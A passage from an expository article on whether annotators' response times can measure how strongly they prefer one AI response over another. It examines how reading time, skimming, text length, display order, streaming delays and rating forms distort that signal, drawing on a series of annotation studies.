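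In the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1.5, raising the drift (the strength of preference) from 0.2 to 1 shortens the mean decision time by 0.8 seconds. Raising it from 0 (complete indifference) to 3 shortens the mean by 1.75 seconds. The spread in reading time is 166 seconds, about 200 times the 0.8-second difference. A boundary of 1.5 is typical of people choosing snacks, and weighing two long texts must take longer. But even if every decision took ten times as long, the 0.8 seconds would become 8, about 5% of the spread in reading time.

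For the example pair, subtracting an estimated reading time would not reliably reveal the 0.8 seconds that the analyst wants to detect. An error of one word per minute in the annotator's assumed reading speed (239 instead of 238, say) changes the estimate by 1.2 seconds, and nobody knows an annotator's speed on a particular text that precisely.

The attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At 238 words per minute, that is enough time to read 457 words, yet in half of the comparisons the longer document had at least 595. This is partly because each attorney compared the same three documents in all three possible pairs, so the later comparisons involved documents they had already seen. Repetition is another reason reading time can differ from what word count would predict, since a pair totaling 2,000 words may take ten minutes when it comes first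 and one minute when it comes third.

### What reading does to the v/a formula

The v/a formula divides the mean choice by the mean decision time. Suppose an analyst has only the whole latency and divides by that instead. The table shows the results if everyone has a boundary of 1.5 and takes 292 seconds to read the example pair.

| Drift v | Mean choice | Mean decision time | True v/a | Mean choice / (decision time + 292 s) |
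|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.291 | 2.2 s | 0.13 | 0.00099 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 1.4 s | 0.67 | 0.00308 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.75 s | 1.33 | 0.00339 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 0.50 s | 2.00 | 0.00341 |

All the estimates are now tiny, which wouldn't matter if their proportions were right. But a drift of 1 is five times as strong as a drift of 0.2, and the estimates in the last column differ by a factor of only 3.1. The mean choices differ by the same factor (0.905 / 0.291) because the denominator is now almost constant, so the analyst is in effect using only the mean choice.

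The analyst would do better to ignore the times and use the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the log odds instead of the mean choice. With enough choices, it gives score gaps of 0.6 and 3 for these two drifts, which is the correct fivefold difference. Response times helped in the formula because dividing by decision time exactly cancels the flattening of the mean choice near 1. When the denominator also includes 292 seconds of reading, the flattening remains.

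The loss is worst for nearly unanimous choices, where response times were meant to be most useful. A drift of 3 is 50% stronger than a drift of 2, but their values in the last column differ by only about 0.6%. If every decision took ten times as long, the difference would still be only 1.3%.

Real pairs vary in length, so the estimates can end up in the wrong order, which wouldn't happen if all pairs had the same reading time. Doubling the text to 2,320 words raises the reading time to 585 seconds and lowers the estimate for a drift of 1 from 0.0031 to 0.0015, so the preference looks half as strong even though it hasn't changed.

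Differences in length can also make the weaker of two preferences look stronger. A pair with only 400 words, including the prompt, and a drift of 0.5 needs 101 seconds of reading, and the formula gives 0.0062. The example pair, with a drift of 1, gets 0.0031. The weaker preference looks twice as strong as the other, though it is half as strong. An analyst who ranks pairs from fastest to slowest instead of using the formula makes the same mistake, because latency depends mostly on length when lengths vary this much, so the short pair comes first.

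### Length also affects the preference

Length affects which AI response people choose as well as how long they take, which makes it harder to deal with. If it only added time, an analyst could compare pairs of equal length or collect enough data for the differences to cancel out.

In the votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the longer answer usually won, but it may have won because it was better. Yang and colleagues tested the role of length by having Claude write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they set by instructing it to be more or less thorough, precise and willing to take a position. Attorneys made 1,530 comparisons and picked the document from the higher level 67% of the time. However, that document was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a preference for long documents could have produced the same result.

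To separate the two, the researchers reversed the lengths. They kept each "excellent" document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the original attorneys then judged 300 of these new pairs, all based on pairs they had judged before. The excellent document won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones.

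Yang and colleagues use a simple model to work out how much of the original advantage goes with length. They assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 of the original 20.3 points above chance for Q. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of those 20.3 points, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

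They caution that the result doesn't necessarily mean the attorneys were biased. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions and contain more careful reasoning, so length and quality could be hard to separate even in principle. Asking the model for a longer document may also have made it write a better one, which would break the assumption that only the length changed.

Length confounds response times whether the attorneys liked the longer documents for their substance or for length itself, because the extra words came with both a change in preference and more to read.

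It is less clear whether a bigger difference in length strengthens the preference. Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four groups by the gap in word count. From the smallest gap to the largest, the higher-quality document won 64.0%, 67.1%, 70.7% and 65.7% of the time. They found no clear trend and suggested that people may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is. However, win rates are a rough guide to preference strength, and these documents also differed in quality.

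When extra length does strengthen a preference, the added reading time raises the latency, even though a stronger preference should lower it. The example pair has 300 more words than a pair in which both AI responses have 400 words, and those words take another 76 seconds to read. If they turn a weak preference for the longer response (a drift of 0.2) into a clear one (a drift of 1), the decision itself gets 0.8 seconds faster. The total time is still about 75 seconds longer, so anyone inferring preference strength from speed would conclude that the preference had become weaker.

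Length can also make the drift-diffusion model look better than it is. Language models may write more about difficult questions, and annotators may find it hard to say which of two long answers to such a question is better. Slow choices would then tend to go with weak preferences, as the model predicts, even though nearly all the extra time was spent reading. A researcher who compared latency with stated preference strength would find the expected correlation, but it could disappear or change sign on prompts where long answers were just more thorough.

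The length of a text may also affect how well people judge it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals whether an AI model's answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and seven contained a planted error. People rejected wrong answers an estimated 54% of the time when they were medium-length, compared with 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. Length made little difference when the answer was right.

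If this holds for longer texts, annotators could miss a serious mistake in a 700-word AI response that they would have caught in a shorter one, which could change their preference. But the evidence is weak. The seven wrong answers were divided among three length groups, so each estimate depends on two or three problems, and the confidence intervals overlap. Friedman and colleagues also note that longer answers took longer to read, so they couldn't tell whether the amount of information, the reading time or tiredness was responsible.

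Length may sometimes make a choice faster. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attorneys may have been quick partly because they relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. An annotator who takes length as a sign of thoroughness could choose almost at once, without reading either document, and the speed would look like a strong preference. But the attorneys picked the higher-quality document 65% of the time in the faster half of the evaluations, compared with 71% in the slower half. The difference is small, but if quick choices mainly came from people who saw a clear difference in quality, the faster half should have the higher percentage.

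## Do people read both AI responses before they choose?

The estimate of 292 seconds for the example pair assumes that the annotator reads every word exactly once. People often skip some parts or reread others. How much they read depends partly on how strongly they already prefer one of the AI responses, so reading time partly reflects that preference as well as delaying the decision.

### When it pays to stop reading

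People can skim by reading on only while the next passage is likely to be worth the time. In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) describe readers who monitor how quickly they are gaining information and jump to the start of the next section when the rate drops below a threshold. Duggan and Payne call this "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough.

Bai and colleagues built a computer model of reading on a similar principle. They rewarded the simulated reader for understanding the text and penalized it for time and eye movements. At each step it could continue, go back or stop. Like people, it skipped short and predictable words and went back after difficult ones.

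For an annotator, a passage is worth reading if it might change the choice. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an annotator thinks response A is ahead by m points on a quality scale. The next 100 words of response B could shift that lead in either direction, by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation s of 10 points. The expected gain from reading them is

gain = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s),

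where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left.

| A's current lead | Chance that the passage reverses the choice | Expected gain from reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 4.0 points |
| 10 points | 16% | 0.8 points |
| 20 points | 2% | 0.08 points |

Reading 100 words takes about 25 seconds. An annotator who values 25 seconds at half a point will read on when the lead is 0 or 10 points and stop when it is 20. An annotator in a hurry, who values 25 seconds at five points, will stop even when the lead is zero. An early stop can therefore come from a strong preference or from impatience, and the two look identical in a log of times. An annotator may also stop early because they expect no surprises in the rest of the text, which makes s small.

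### How people skim

Duggan and Payne tested whether skimming works. In their first experiment, 32 students had a little over five minutes for each of two magazine articles of more than 3,000 words. To finish an article in that time, they would have had to read 600 words per minute. Each student skimmed one article and read only the first or second half of the other at a normal pace. They then judged whether statements were consistent with the article.

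Skimmers did better on the main ideas, with a sensitivity score of 1.67 against 1.13 (zero means guessing). They did no better on minor details or on inferences from the text. They were also more inclined to answer "true", and accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32% after reading half the text. An annotator who skims might similarly get the gist of both AI responses but be wrong about what one of them says.

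The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, where the comparison group read half of every paragraph. This suggests that skimmers gained mainly by sampling the whole article, and less by finding its most important parts. However, Duggan and Payne (2011) re-examined the eye movements from that experiment in *Skim reading by satisficing* and concluded that readers had focused on the most important information and remembered more as a result.

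The eye movements also showed that skimmers consistently favored beginnings. They spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of the page, and more on earlier pages than on later ones. This fits the stopping rule, since a reader has to start a paragraph to find out whether it is worth finishing.

People skim without a deadline too. *How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) reported that 79% of test users always scanned a new page and 16% read word by word. In *How Little Do Users Read?*, Nielsen (2008) analyzed other researchers' recordings of 25 people's everyday browsing. He dropped nearly empty pages and visits of under 4 seconds or over 10 minutes, which left 45,237 page views. The average visit lasted about 25 seconds plus 4.4 seconds for every 100 words on the page. At 250 words per minute, a person can read about 18 words in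 4.4 seconds.

The average page had 593 words, and Nielsen estimated that visitors had time to read at most 28% of them and probably read about 20%. These percentages are rough, since the formula gives 51 seconds for a page of that length, which is enough time to read 36%. Annotators probably read more than this, because they have agreed to compare two texts and can't leave for another site, but they probably still skip some of the text.

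### Stopping once the difference is clear

*Continue or Stop Reading?* (López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire, 2012) studied people who read in order to choose. The 22 participants were given a topic, such as mountain tourism, and two French paragraphs of about 30 words each. They picked the paragraph more closely related to the topic. A new paragraph then replaced the one they rejected, until they had seen seven.

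An eye tracker recorded which words people had looked at before they abandoned a paragraph. The researchers used a statistical measure of word meaning to score how closely those words matched the topic, and calculated the gap between the scores of the two paragraphs. They then fitted a rule for when people stop:

gap needed to stop = 1.768 − 0.090 × number of fixations,

where a fixation is a pause of the eye on the text. After 10 fixations, a reader needs a gap of about 0.86 to stop. After 15, a gap of 0.42 is enough.

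People therefore stop reading sooner when the difference between the paragraphs is bigger. This resembles a drift-diffusion model whose boundaries move closer together over time, except that people gather the evidence by reading.

The rule is approximate. On data set aside for testing, its predicted stopping point was off by an average of 6.6 fixations, compared with 11.5 for the best random rule. It also covers only cases where the competing paragraph was a good match for the topic. Relevance to a topic is easier to judge from a few words than the overall quality of a long AI response, which might contain a serious error in its last paragraph.

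### What annotators read in PreferRead

In a mouse-tracking experiment, de Langis and colleagues collected PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of AI responses with three annotators per pair. They recruited 300 native English speakers online, and each judged 10 pairs. Participants moved the pointer over blurred text to uncover it, and a word counted as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

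By this standard, annotators read 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of the words in the AI responses. People skip many short or predictable words even when they read carefully, so these figures don't mean that annotators left nearly half of each response unread. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study, found that readers' eyes never rested on about half of the words, although the AI responses averaged only 58 words.

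The position of the skipped words is more informative, since they cluster near the ends of AI responses. On average, annotators skipped 21.71 words in the responses they rejected and 15.63 in the ones they chose. The paper gives these figures in words, but the unit is a little uncertain. At 55% coverage, around 60 words per response would go unread, so either "skipped" has a narrower meaning here or the figures are percentages. If they are words, the difference of six would take about two seconds to read.

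That saving is small, but it exceeds the 0.8 seconds of decision time that separated a weak preference from a clear one in the earlier drift-diffusion example. It could be larger for longer responses. The instructions also told people to read both responses carefully, so annotators under less supervision may skip more.

Re-reading, by contrast, adds time. In 54% of trials, people returned to the prompt or a response for at least a second, which the researchers counted as re-reading. People re-read their chosen response in 38% of trials, the rejected one in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last, which looks like a final check before submitting. If so, some annotators spend extra time on a choice they have already made.

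### Slow reading and disagreement

PreferRead does not directly measure preference strength, but it shows whether annotators agreed. Agreement is a rough proxy for a strong preference, because most people should choose an AI response that is much better than the other.

| Measure | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Moves between the prompt and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |
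| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |
| Re-reading | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between the two responses | Less common | More common |

Annotators who disagreed took 23 milliseconds longer per word, which would add 25 seconds over the 1,100 words of AI responses in the example pair. The preference-strength view predicts a difference in this direction, but the effect is weak. If the test included all 3,000 possible pairings of annotators, its result implies a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to show whether a particular annotator's preference was strong.

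Re-reading and going back and forth both add time, but re-reading was more common among people who agreed and going back and forth was more common among people who disagreed. An extra 20 seconds could therefore come from someone confirming a clear choice or from someone who can't decide. Re-reading was no more common when the two responses had similar meanings, although one might expect those pairs to be harder.

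The share of words read was almost the same in both groups. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people may read less of the responses because they are careless or because the decision is clear-cut. Careless decisions should lower agreement and clear-cut ones should raise it, so the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also removed trials in which someone read less than 10% of the words, so the data exclude the most extreme cases.

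Agreement is also a poor measure of preference strength because people with strong but opposite tastes will disagree, while two people who barely care will agree half the time by chance. Pairs of annotators in PreferRead agreed only 59% of the time, so chance could account for most of their agreement. The link between reading time and preference strength might be stronger than these data suggest.

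PreferRead also differs from ordinary annotation in text length and display. Its texts are shorter than many current AI responses, partly because the researchers left out the longest tenth of the source material, and the temptation to stop early presumably grows with length. Its display blurs the text and uncovers only a few words at a time under the mouse, so annotators can't glance over a whole page before reading, as Duggan and Payne's skimmers tended to do. An annotator with a normal screen can see at once that one response is a solid block of text and the other has a table, and may decide on that basis where to read, or even which response to choose.

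### Do people spend longer on the response they prefer?

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 695 side-by-side comparisons on a more ordinary display and used webcams to estimate where people were looking. People usually reached the end of short responses quickly and then went back over them. They moved through long responses more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. Individuals varied a great deal, and some barely read the responses.

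People were more likely to prefer a response the further they read into it, and they tended to spend more time on the response they liked. A model that used these gaze and mouse records predicted the choice correctly 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only the text. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found that gaze data made a reward model better at predicting preferences.

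These results show that reading behaviour helps predict which response a person prefers, but they provide less evidence about how strong the preference is. Reading behaviour could also affect the preference, since someone who never reaches the end of a response can't give it credit for what is there.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern. Their 24 participants read AI responses one at a time and spent slightly longer per word on the rejected ones. The comparison is less direct because the "chosen" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not from the participants. But the two findings may be compatible, since a person can spend more total time on a good response because they finish it, and more time per word on a bad one because it is confusing. If so, whether a longer time suggests a better or worse response depends on whether the analyst measures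 total time or time per word.

### Why reading time can't simply be subtracted

If everyone read everything once, an analyst could estimate decision time by subtracting the time needed to read a pair from the latency. The table shows other ways of reading the example pair, all at 238 words per minute.

| What the annotator reads after the prompt | Total words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Both AI responses in full | 1,160 | 292 s |
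| The 400-word response and 100 words of the 700-word one | 560 | 141 s |
| 100 words of the 400-word response and all of the 700-word one | 860 | 217 s |
| 100 words of each | 260 | 66 s |
| Both in full, then the 700-word response again | 1,860 | 469 s |

Suppose an annotator reads the 400-word response, reads 100 words of the other, sees that it is much worse, and chooses two seconds later. The latency is 143 seconds. Subtracting the assumed reading time of 292 seconds gives a decision time of −149 seconds, which is impossible.

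The time saved also depends on which response the annotator stops reading. If they give up on the 700-word response after 100 words, reading takes 141 seconds. If they give up on the 400-word response after 100 words, it takes 217 seconds. The preference could be equally strong in both cases, but the times differ by 76 seconds because the annotator skips 600 words in the first case and 300 in the second.

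Subtracting reading time can mislead even when the result is positive, because the right adjustment depends on how much people read. An extra 300 words take 76 seconds to read in full, but Nielsen's formula adds only 13 seconds for them. If annotators skimmed like web visitors, an analyst who subtracted 76 seconds would make the longer pair look about a minute too fast, and might mistake the result for a strong preference.

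If the analyst could measure each annotator's actual reading time, for instance by tracking the mouse, they could subtract that instead. For the annotator who stopped early, this would correctly leave two seconds of decision time. But it would also discard the fact that the annotator read for 151 fewer seconds, which may be the clearest sign of a strong preference in the record. Statisticians would call reading time a mediator here, because preference strength affects latency partly by changing how much people read.

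Keeping reading time in the measure preserves that signal, but also the effects of text length, reading speed and carelessness. Carelessness is especially hard to separate from a strong preference because both shorten reading time. To check for carelessness, Chang and colleagues asked workers to summarise each conversation. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one threshold for how much they had looked at the responses. After examining the summaries, the researchers removed 24 workers. A rule based only on the amount of reading would have excluded all 39, including some who had apparently understood enough to write an acceptable summary.

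## How do position, streaming and the rating form change the time?

The interface also affects how long a judgment takes. An annotator has to read one of the two AI responses first, may have to read while the text is still arriving, and must enter the verdict on a form. Each of these can add or remove many seconds without changing the annotator's preference. Position and streaming may also change which response the annotator prefers, and then correcting the time is not enough.

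### Position and the choice

People judge later texts against earlier ones. For *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) watched ten experienced examiners think aloud while ranking exam scripts in packs of four. Nine compared the scripts as they read, making remarks such as "I don't think it's as good as the first one". Those who ranked scripts along the way usually put the first one in the middle and moved it as they read the others. One examiner started with a different script in each pack because "otherwise I find you end up with all the A's being number ones".

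Raters may also use the first text as a standard for judging the second. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowdworkers rated chatbot replies. Those who also saw a reference reply with a score of 100 gave ratings that were closer to 100, and generally more consistent, than those who didn't. This is only indirect evidence about order, because the first response in a pair has no score attached.

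Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared how often people preferred the first and second responses in a large set of human comparisons. After they combined several people's verdicts on each pair, the second response was ahead in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from pairs where one response was only "slightly better" (18.5% for the second, 14.8% for the first). The response annotators read last may make a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

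Showing each pair in both orders would separate them. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes an experiment in which human annotators judged 15 pairs of model outputs in both orders. The researchers counted the pairs on which each person showed a bias. These counts need careful interpretation, because someone who chooses at random will pick the same position both times in about half of the pairs. The design also suits choices better than times, because the annotator has already read both texts by the second showing and will probably be faster.

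The French arena compar:IA randomly assigns answers to the left and right positions. Chen and colleagues found that when both answers were newly generated, the left one won 50% of the votes that weren't ties, though the sample was too small to rule out a bias of a few points. Together, these studies suggest that position has at most a modest effect on which text people choose.

### Position and the time

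Position can change the time even if it has no effect on the choice. Suppose an annotator reads the prompt and all of whichever AI response comes first, then stops halfway through the other. For the example pair, at 238 words per minute, the reading time depends on the order:

| First AI response | Words read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The 400-word one | 60 + 400 + 350 = 810 | 204 s |
| The 700-word one | 60 + 700 + 200 = 960 | 242 s |

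The two orders differ by 38 seconds. If the annotator reads a fraction f of the second text, the general formula is

difference between orders = (1 − f) × difference in length / reading speed.

The difference disappears if the texts are equally long or the annotator reads both to the end.

Randomising the order removes the average bias. If a developer always shows the old model's response first and the new model's second, any tendency to favour the second text helps the new model, and any tendency to stop reading it early shortens the reading time only for the new model's responses. With a random order, these tendencies affect both models equally on average. In the example, half of the annotators take 204 seconds and half take 242, for an average of 223.

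But the random order also adds variance. For this pair, the standard deviation from order alone is 19 seconds, far more than the 0.8 seconds between a weak and a clear preference in the drift-diffusion example. With three annotators, the average is about 6 seconds off if two see one order and one sees the other, and 19 seconds off if all three see the same order, which happens a quarter of the time. More annotators would reduce the error, but most training pairs have only one.

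How much order changes the reading time depends on the lengths of the two texts. In Yang and colleagues' study, swapping the order of two legal documents that differed by at least 962 words would change the reading time by at least 121 seconds under the same stopping rule. No single correction for order can therefore suit both those pairs and pairs of equal length.

The effect of order on reading time also depends on which text the annotator prefers. An annotator might read the first text in full, because there is nothing yet to compare it with, then stop 100 words into the second if it is clearly worse, or finish it if it is better.

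| | 400-word response first | 700-word response first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the 400-word response | 141 s | 292 s | 217 s |
| Strongly prefers the 700-word response | 292 s | 217 s | 255 s |

The preference is equally strong in all four cases, but the slowest takes twice as long as the fastest. Putting the short text first shortens the time by 151 seconds for people who prefer it and lengthens it by 76 seconds for those who prefer the long one. Randomising the order doesn't remove the 38-second difference between the two groups' average times, so people who prefer the longer text would still appear to have weaker preferences.

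An analyst can record the order in which texts appear on the screen, but people may read them in a different order. Only three of the ten examiners opened the scripts in the order the software presented them, while six read both scripts from one exam year before those from the other. Six examiners also went back to earlier scripts, generally to confirm a ranking or to decide between two close scripts. Even when two texts are side by side, Chang and colleagues found that people read the left one faster than the right.

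### When the clock starts

Streamed text doesn't appear all at once, so the software could start timing when the user submits the prompt, when the first word appears, or when the last word appears.

Suppose someone submits the prompt for the example pair, reads both AI responses in full and chooses two seconds after finishing. Reading 1,100 words takes 277 seconds, so the choice comes 279 seconds after the first word. Both texts stream at 25 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At roughly four tokens for every three words, the 700-word text takes 37 seconds to arrive. The table also shows a longer wait for the first word and a stream at half the speed.

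| Start of the clock | First word after 2 s | First word after 20 s | First word after 2 s, half the streaming speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt submitted | 281 s | 299 s | 281 s |
| First word | 279 s | 279 s | 279 s |
| Last word | 242 s | 242 s | 205 s |

The annotator behaves identically in every case once the text appears. Starting the timer at the prompt makes a slow model look like a hard choice. Starting it at the last word makes the choice look easier, because the latency leaves out any reading done during streaming, and a slower stream allows more of that reading. This start point can also give a negative latency if the annotator chooses before the text is complete. Starting at the first word works best of the three here, but only because both streams run faster than the annotator reads. With a slower stream, the latency would include time spent waiting for text.

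These delays are common on real sites. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that the median answer took 20 seconds to generate, and the middle half took between 9 and 39 seconds. The median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers. The site shows neither answer until both models have started, but one can still finish long before the other. Visitors gave an answer slightly more thumbs-ups when the one beside it was slow, presumably because they could react to the finished text while they waited.

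### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

In March 2026 compar:IA began storing answers to save money, which accidentally created an experiment on delivery. When a visitor entered an opening prompt that the same model had answered recently, the software randomly either requested a new answer or replayed a stored one. The developers meant replays to appear gradually, in about fifteen pieces, but a bug cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, so the whole text appeared almost at once, usually while the other answer was still arriving.

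Chen and colleagues identified 11,699 answers that could have been either new or replayed, and 65% of them were replays. In the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a new answer, the replay won 22% of the time. Comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for which models were competing, they estimated that being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4).

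The stored answers could have been worse texts, so the researchers also compared how the same text did in each form. The 265 texts with decisive votes in both forms won, on average, 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. The site's random draw did not determine this comparison, but differences in wording can't explain the result.

Voters didn't give speed as their reason. With the wording held constant, they were 23 points less likely to tag a replayed text as "complete", 12 points more likely to tag it as "superficial" and 7 points more likely to tag it as "incorrect". An analyst reading these tags would think people had found fault with the content.

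Among visitors who voted, a replay on one side also reduced the chance of a tie by 9.8 percentage points, from a base of 36.1%. Some visitors who would otherwise have called the answers equal therefore picked a winner, usually the streamed one. In a dataset for training reward models, these votes would look like a stronger preference for the text of the streamed answer.

This may be because people give credit for visible effort (the labour illusion), or because they find gradually appearing text easier to follow and skim a block that arrives all at once. The votes don't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for timing. If people skim the replayed text, they spend less time on it and also think less of it. Their quick votes against it would then look like strong dislike, when they were quick because people had read less. Chen and colleagues analysed the votes but not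 how long people took to cast them, so nobody has yet tested this.

Part of the penalty comes from the contrast between the two sides. Compared with a new answer beside another new one, a replay received 3.0 points fewer thumbs-up beside a new answer and 1.4 points fewer beside another replay. Showing both texts at once would therefore reduce the penalty and treat the two sides equally, though people might still rate both lower.

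The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary annotation. The experiment covers only repeated prompts, and the ten most common ones account for 62% of the eligible answers. Many of these prompts are short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The estimated penalty was 48 points for answers above 1,500 characters and 19 points for those below 300, but these estimates are imprecise, and a separate test found no clear trend with length.

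Among answers that streamed normally, doubling the generation time had no detectable effect on the vote (95% interval from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4). To separate slowness from the content of an answer, the researchers used days when a model was slower than usual for other visitors. Each doubling did make visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. The harm from replays therefore seems to come from the text appearing all at once, not from speed in general.

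### A longer wait for the first word

People can think more highly of a response when its text appears after a delay. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a GPT-4o assistant whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then streamed at 25 tokens per second in every group. Each person used the assistant for three tasks, such as brainstorming activities for students or improving an email, and afterwards rated its responses on a seven-point scale.

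| Wait for the first word | Thoughtfulness |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.76 |
| 9 s | 6.09 |
| 20 s | 6.11 |

The two-second group rated the responses as less thoughtful than either of the other groups did, and as less useful than the nine-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The wait did not significantly affect ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or how often people submitted prompts. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time, for example to plan the next question or reread the instructions.

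The differences are about a third of a point, and people rated one assistant after three tasks instead of choosing between two texts. But the same effect could occur in a paired comparison if one model starts writing sooner than the other. Tan and colleagues varied only the wait before the first word, while the slowdowns on compar:IA lengthened the whole process, so the two results don't contradict each other.

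Both studies show that how a response is delivered can change the judgment as well as the measured time. If a response starts after 20 seconds, an analyst can subtract those 20 seconds from the latency, but that won't remove any increase in the rating that came from the delay making the response seem more thoughtful.

### Time added by the form

Rating forms add time, and some add more for certain answers than for others. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, for example, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers of only three or four sentences that language models wrote in 2023. Raters scored how far they agreed with eight statements, such as "The answer is accurate", from 1 to 5. If they chose 1 or 2, they had to select from a list of possible faults.

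High ratings took less time than low ones, even among ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for which no list of faults appeared. The list adds a step only for people who disagree, so it could explain part of the extra time for low ratings, but some of that time must have another cause.

People may need longer to judge an answer when they suspect a fault. They may also have had more to read, because for some ratings the form displayed a critique written by GPT-4. In the paper's examples for style, clarity and linguistic correctness, the low-rated answer has a critique and the high-rated one has none. If this was typical, lower ratings came with extra text even when the list stayed hidden.

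Times fell as ratings rose, and a 1 took longer than a 2. If strong opinions were fast, 1 and 5 would have been the quickest ratings, so the results don't fit a simple link between speed and strength of opinion. They show that a form can make the most critical people the slowest, but they don't test the theory for pairs, because people were rating single answers.

Rating time also depends on the type of question. Bulian and colleagues found that raters generally spent longer on the four statements about knowledge, such as accuracy and completeness, than on the four about presentation. If a project adds questions about accuracy halfway through, rating times will probably rise even if the texts and preferences stay the same.

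In pairwise annotation, the extra questions sometimes come before the choice. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated each AI response on five qualities, then chose one of seven options and wrote a justification. The latency up to the choice therefore includes ten ratings. Timing from the last rating would exclude them, but probably also most of the deciding. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the final preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings, so most annotators had presumably largely decided by the time they finished rating.

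The options on the form can change how long a rating takes, especially when the preference is weak. That project offered no tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to look more closely at small differences. Weak preferences should then be slow, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but partly because annotators can't choose a tie. On compar:IA, a visitor who sees no difference can quickly call a tie, so some of the fastest votes may come from people with no preference.

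Written reasons add time that depends on what the annotator has to say. The *HelpSteer3* form requires 10 to 50 words, which would take 15 to 75 seconds to type at an assumed speed of 40 words per minute. Someone with a strong preference might write one short sentence about an obvious error or list every fault in the rejected text. The added time could therefore fall or rise with preference strength, and the direction may differ between annotators.

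Explaining a judgment can take far longer than making it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items for harmlessness and 100 for helpfulness, and afterwards explained each judgment aloud.

| Judgment | Mean time to judge | Mean total with the explanation | Judging as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 56 s | 365 s | 15% |
| Helpfulness | 57 s | 333 s | 17% |

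The logging software stopped the first timer when a rater selected their final rating, so the researchers could separate judging from explaining. With only one timestamp at the end, about five-sixths of the recorded time would have been explanation. The judging times exclude pauses of more than 30 seconds, so they may leave out some silent reading.

The extra work doesn't always take so long. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking passages added only 36 seconds on average, even though annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each response. The researchers suggest that marking added little time because choosing a response already required careful reading and reasoning. But the average could hide large differences between pairs, since a response with ten faults needs more marking than a response with one.

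The time spent on the same form also varies between annotators. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one annotator to 418 for another. Reading both stories at 238 words per minute takes 252 seconds. Subtracting that from the medians leaves 166 seconds for the six ratings for the slowest annotator and −144 for the fastest. The researchers kept the fastest annotator's data, partly because the pace stayed steady throughout.

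Scrolling also adds time. Chang and colleagues found that mouse and eye movements were only weakly related for short responses but strongly related for medium and long ones, because people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. Long texts therefore require extra actions as well as more reading. Checking one response against the other takes longer still when the relevant passage is several screens up, because the annotator has to find it, read it and scroll back to the form instead of just glancing at it.

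## How do expertise, practice and fatigue change the time?

Two people can take very different amounts of time to judge the same pair of responses on the same screen. An annotator who knows the subject reads faster and may spot an error at once, but may also notice doubtful claims and spend minutes checking them. One person's times also vary, because people speed up with practice, get tired, and take more or less care depending on pay and instructions.

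### Where knowledge saves time

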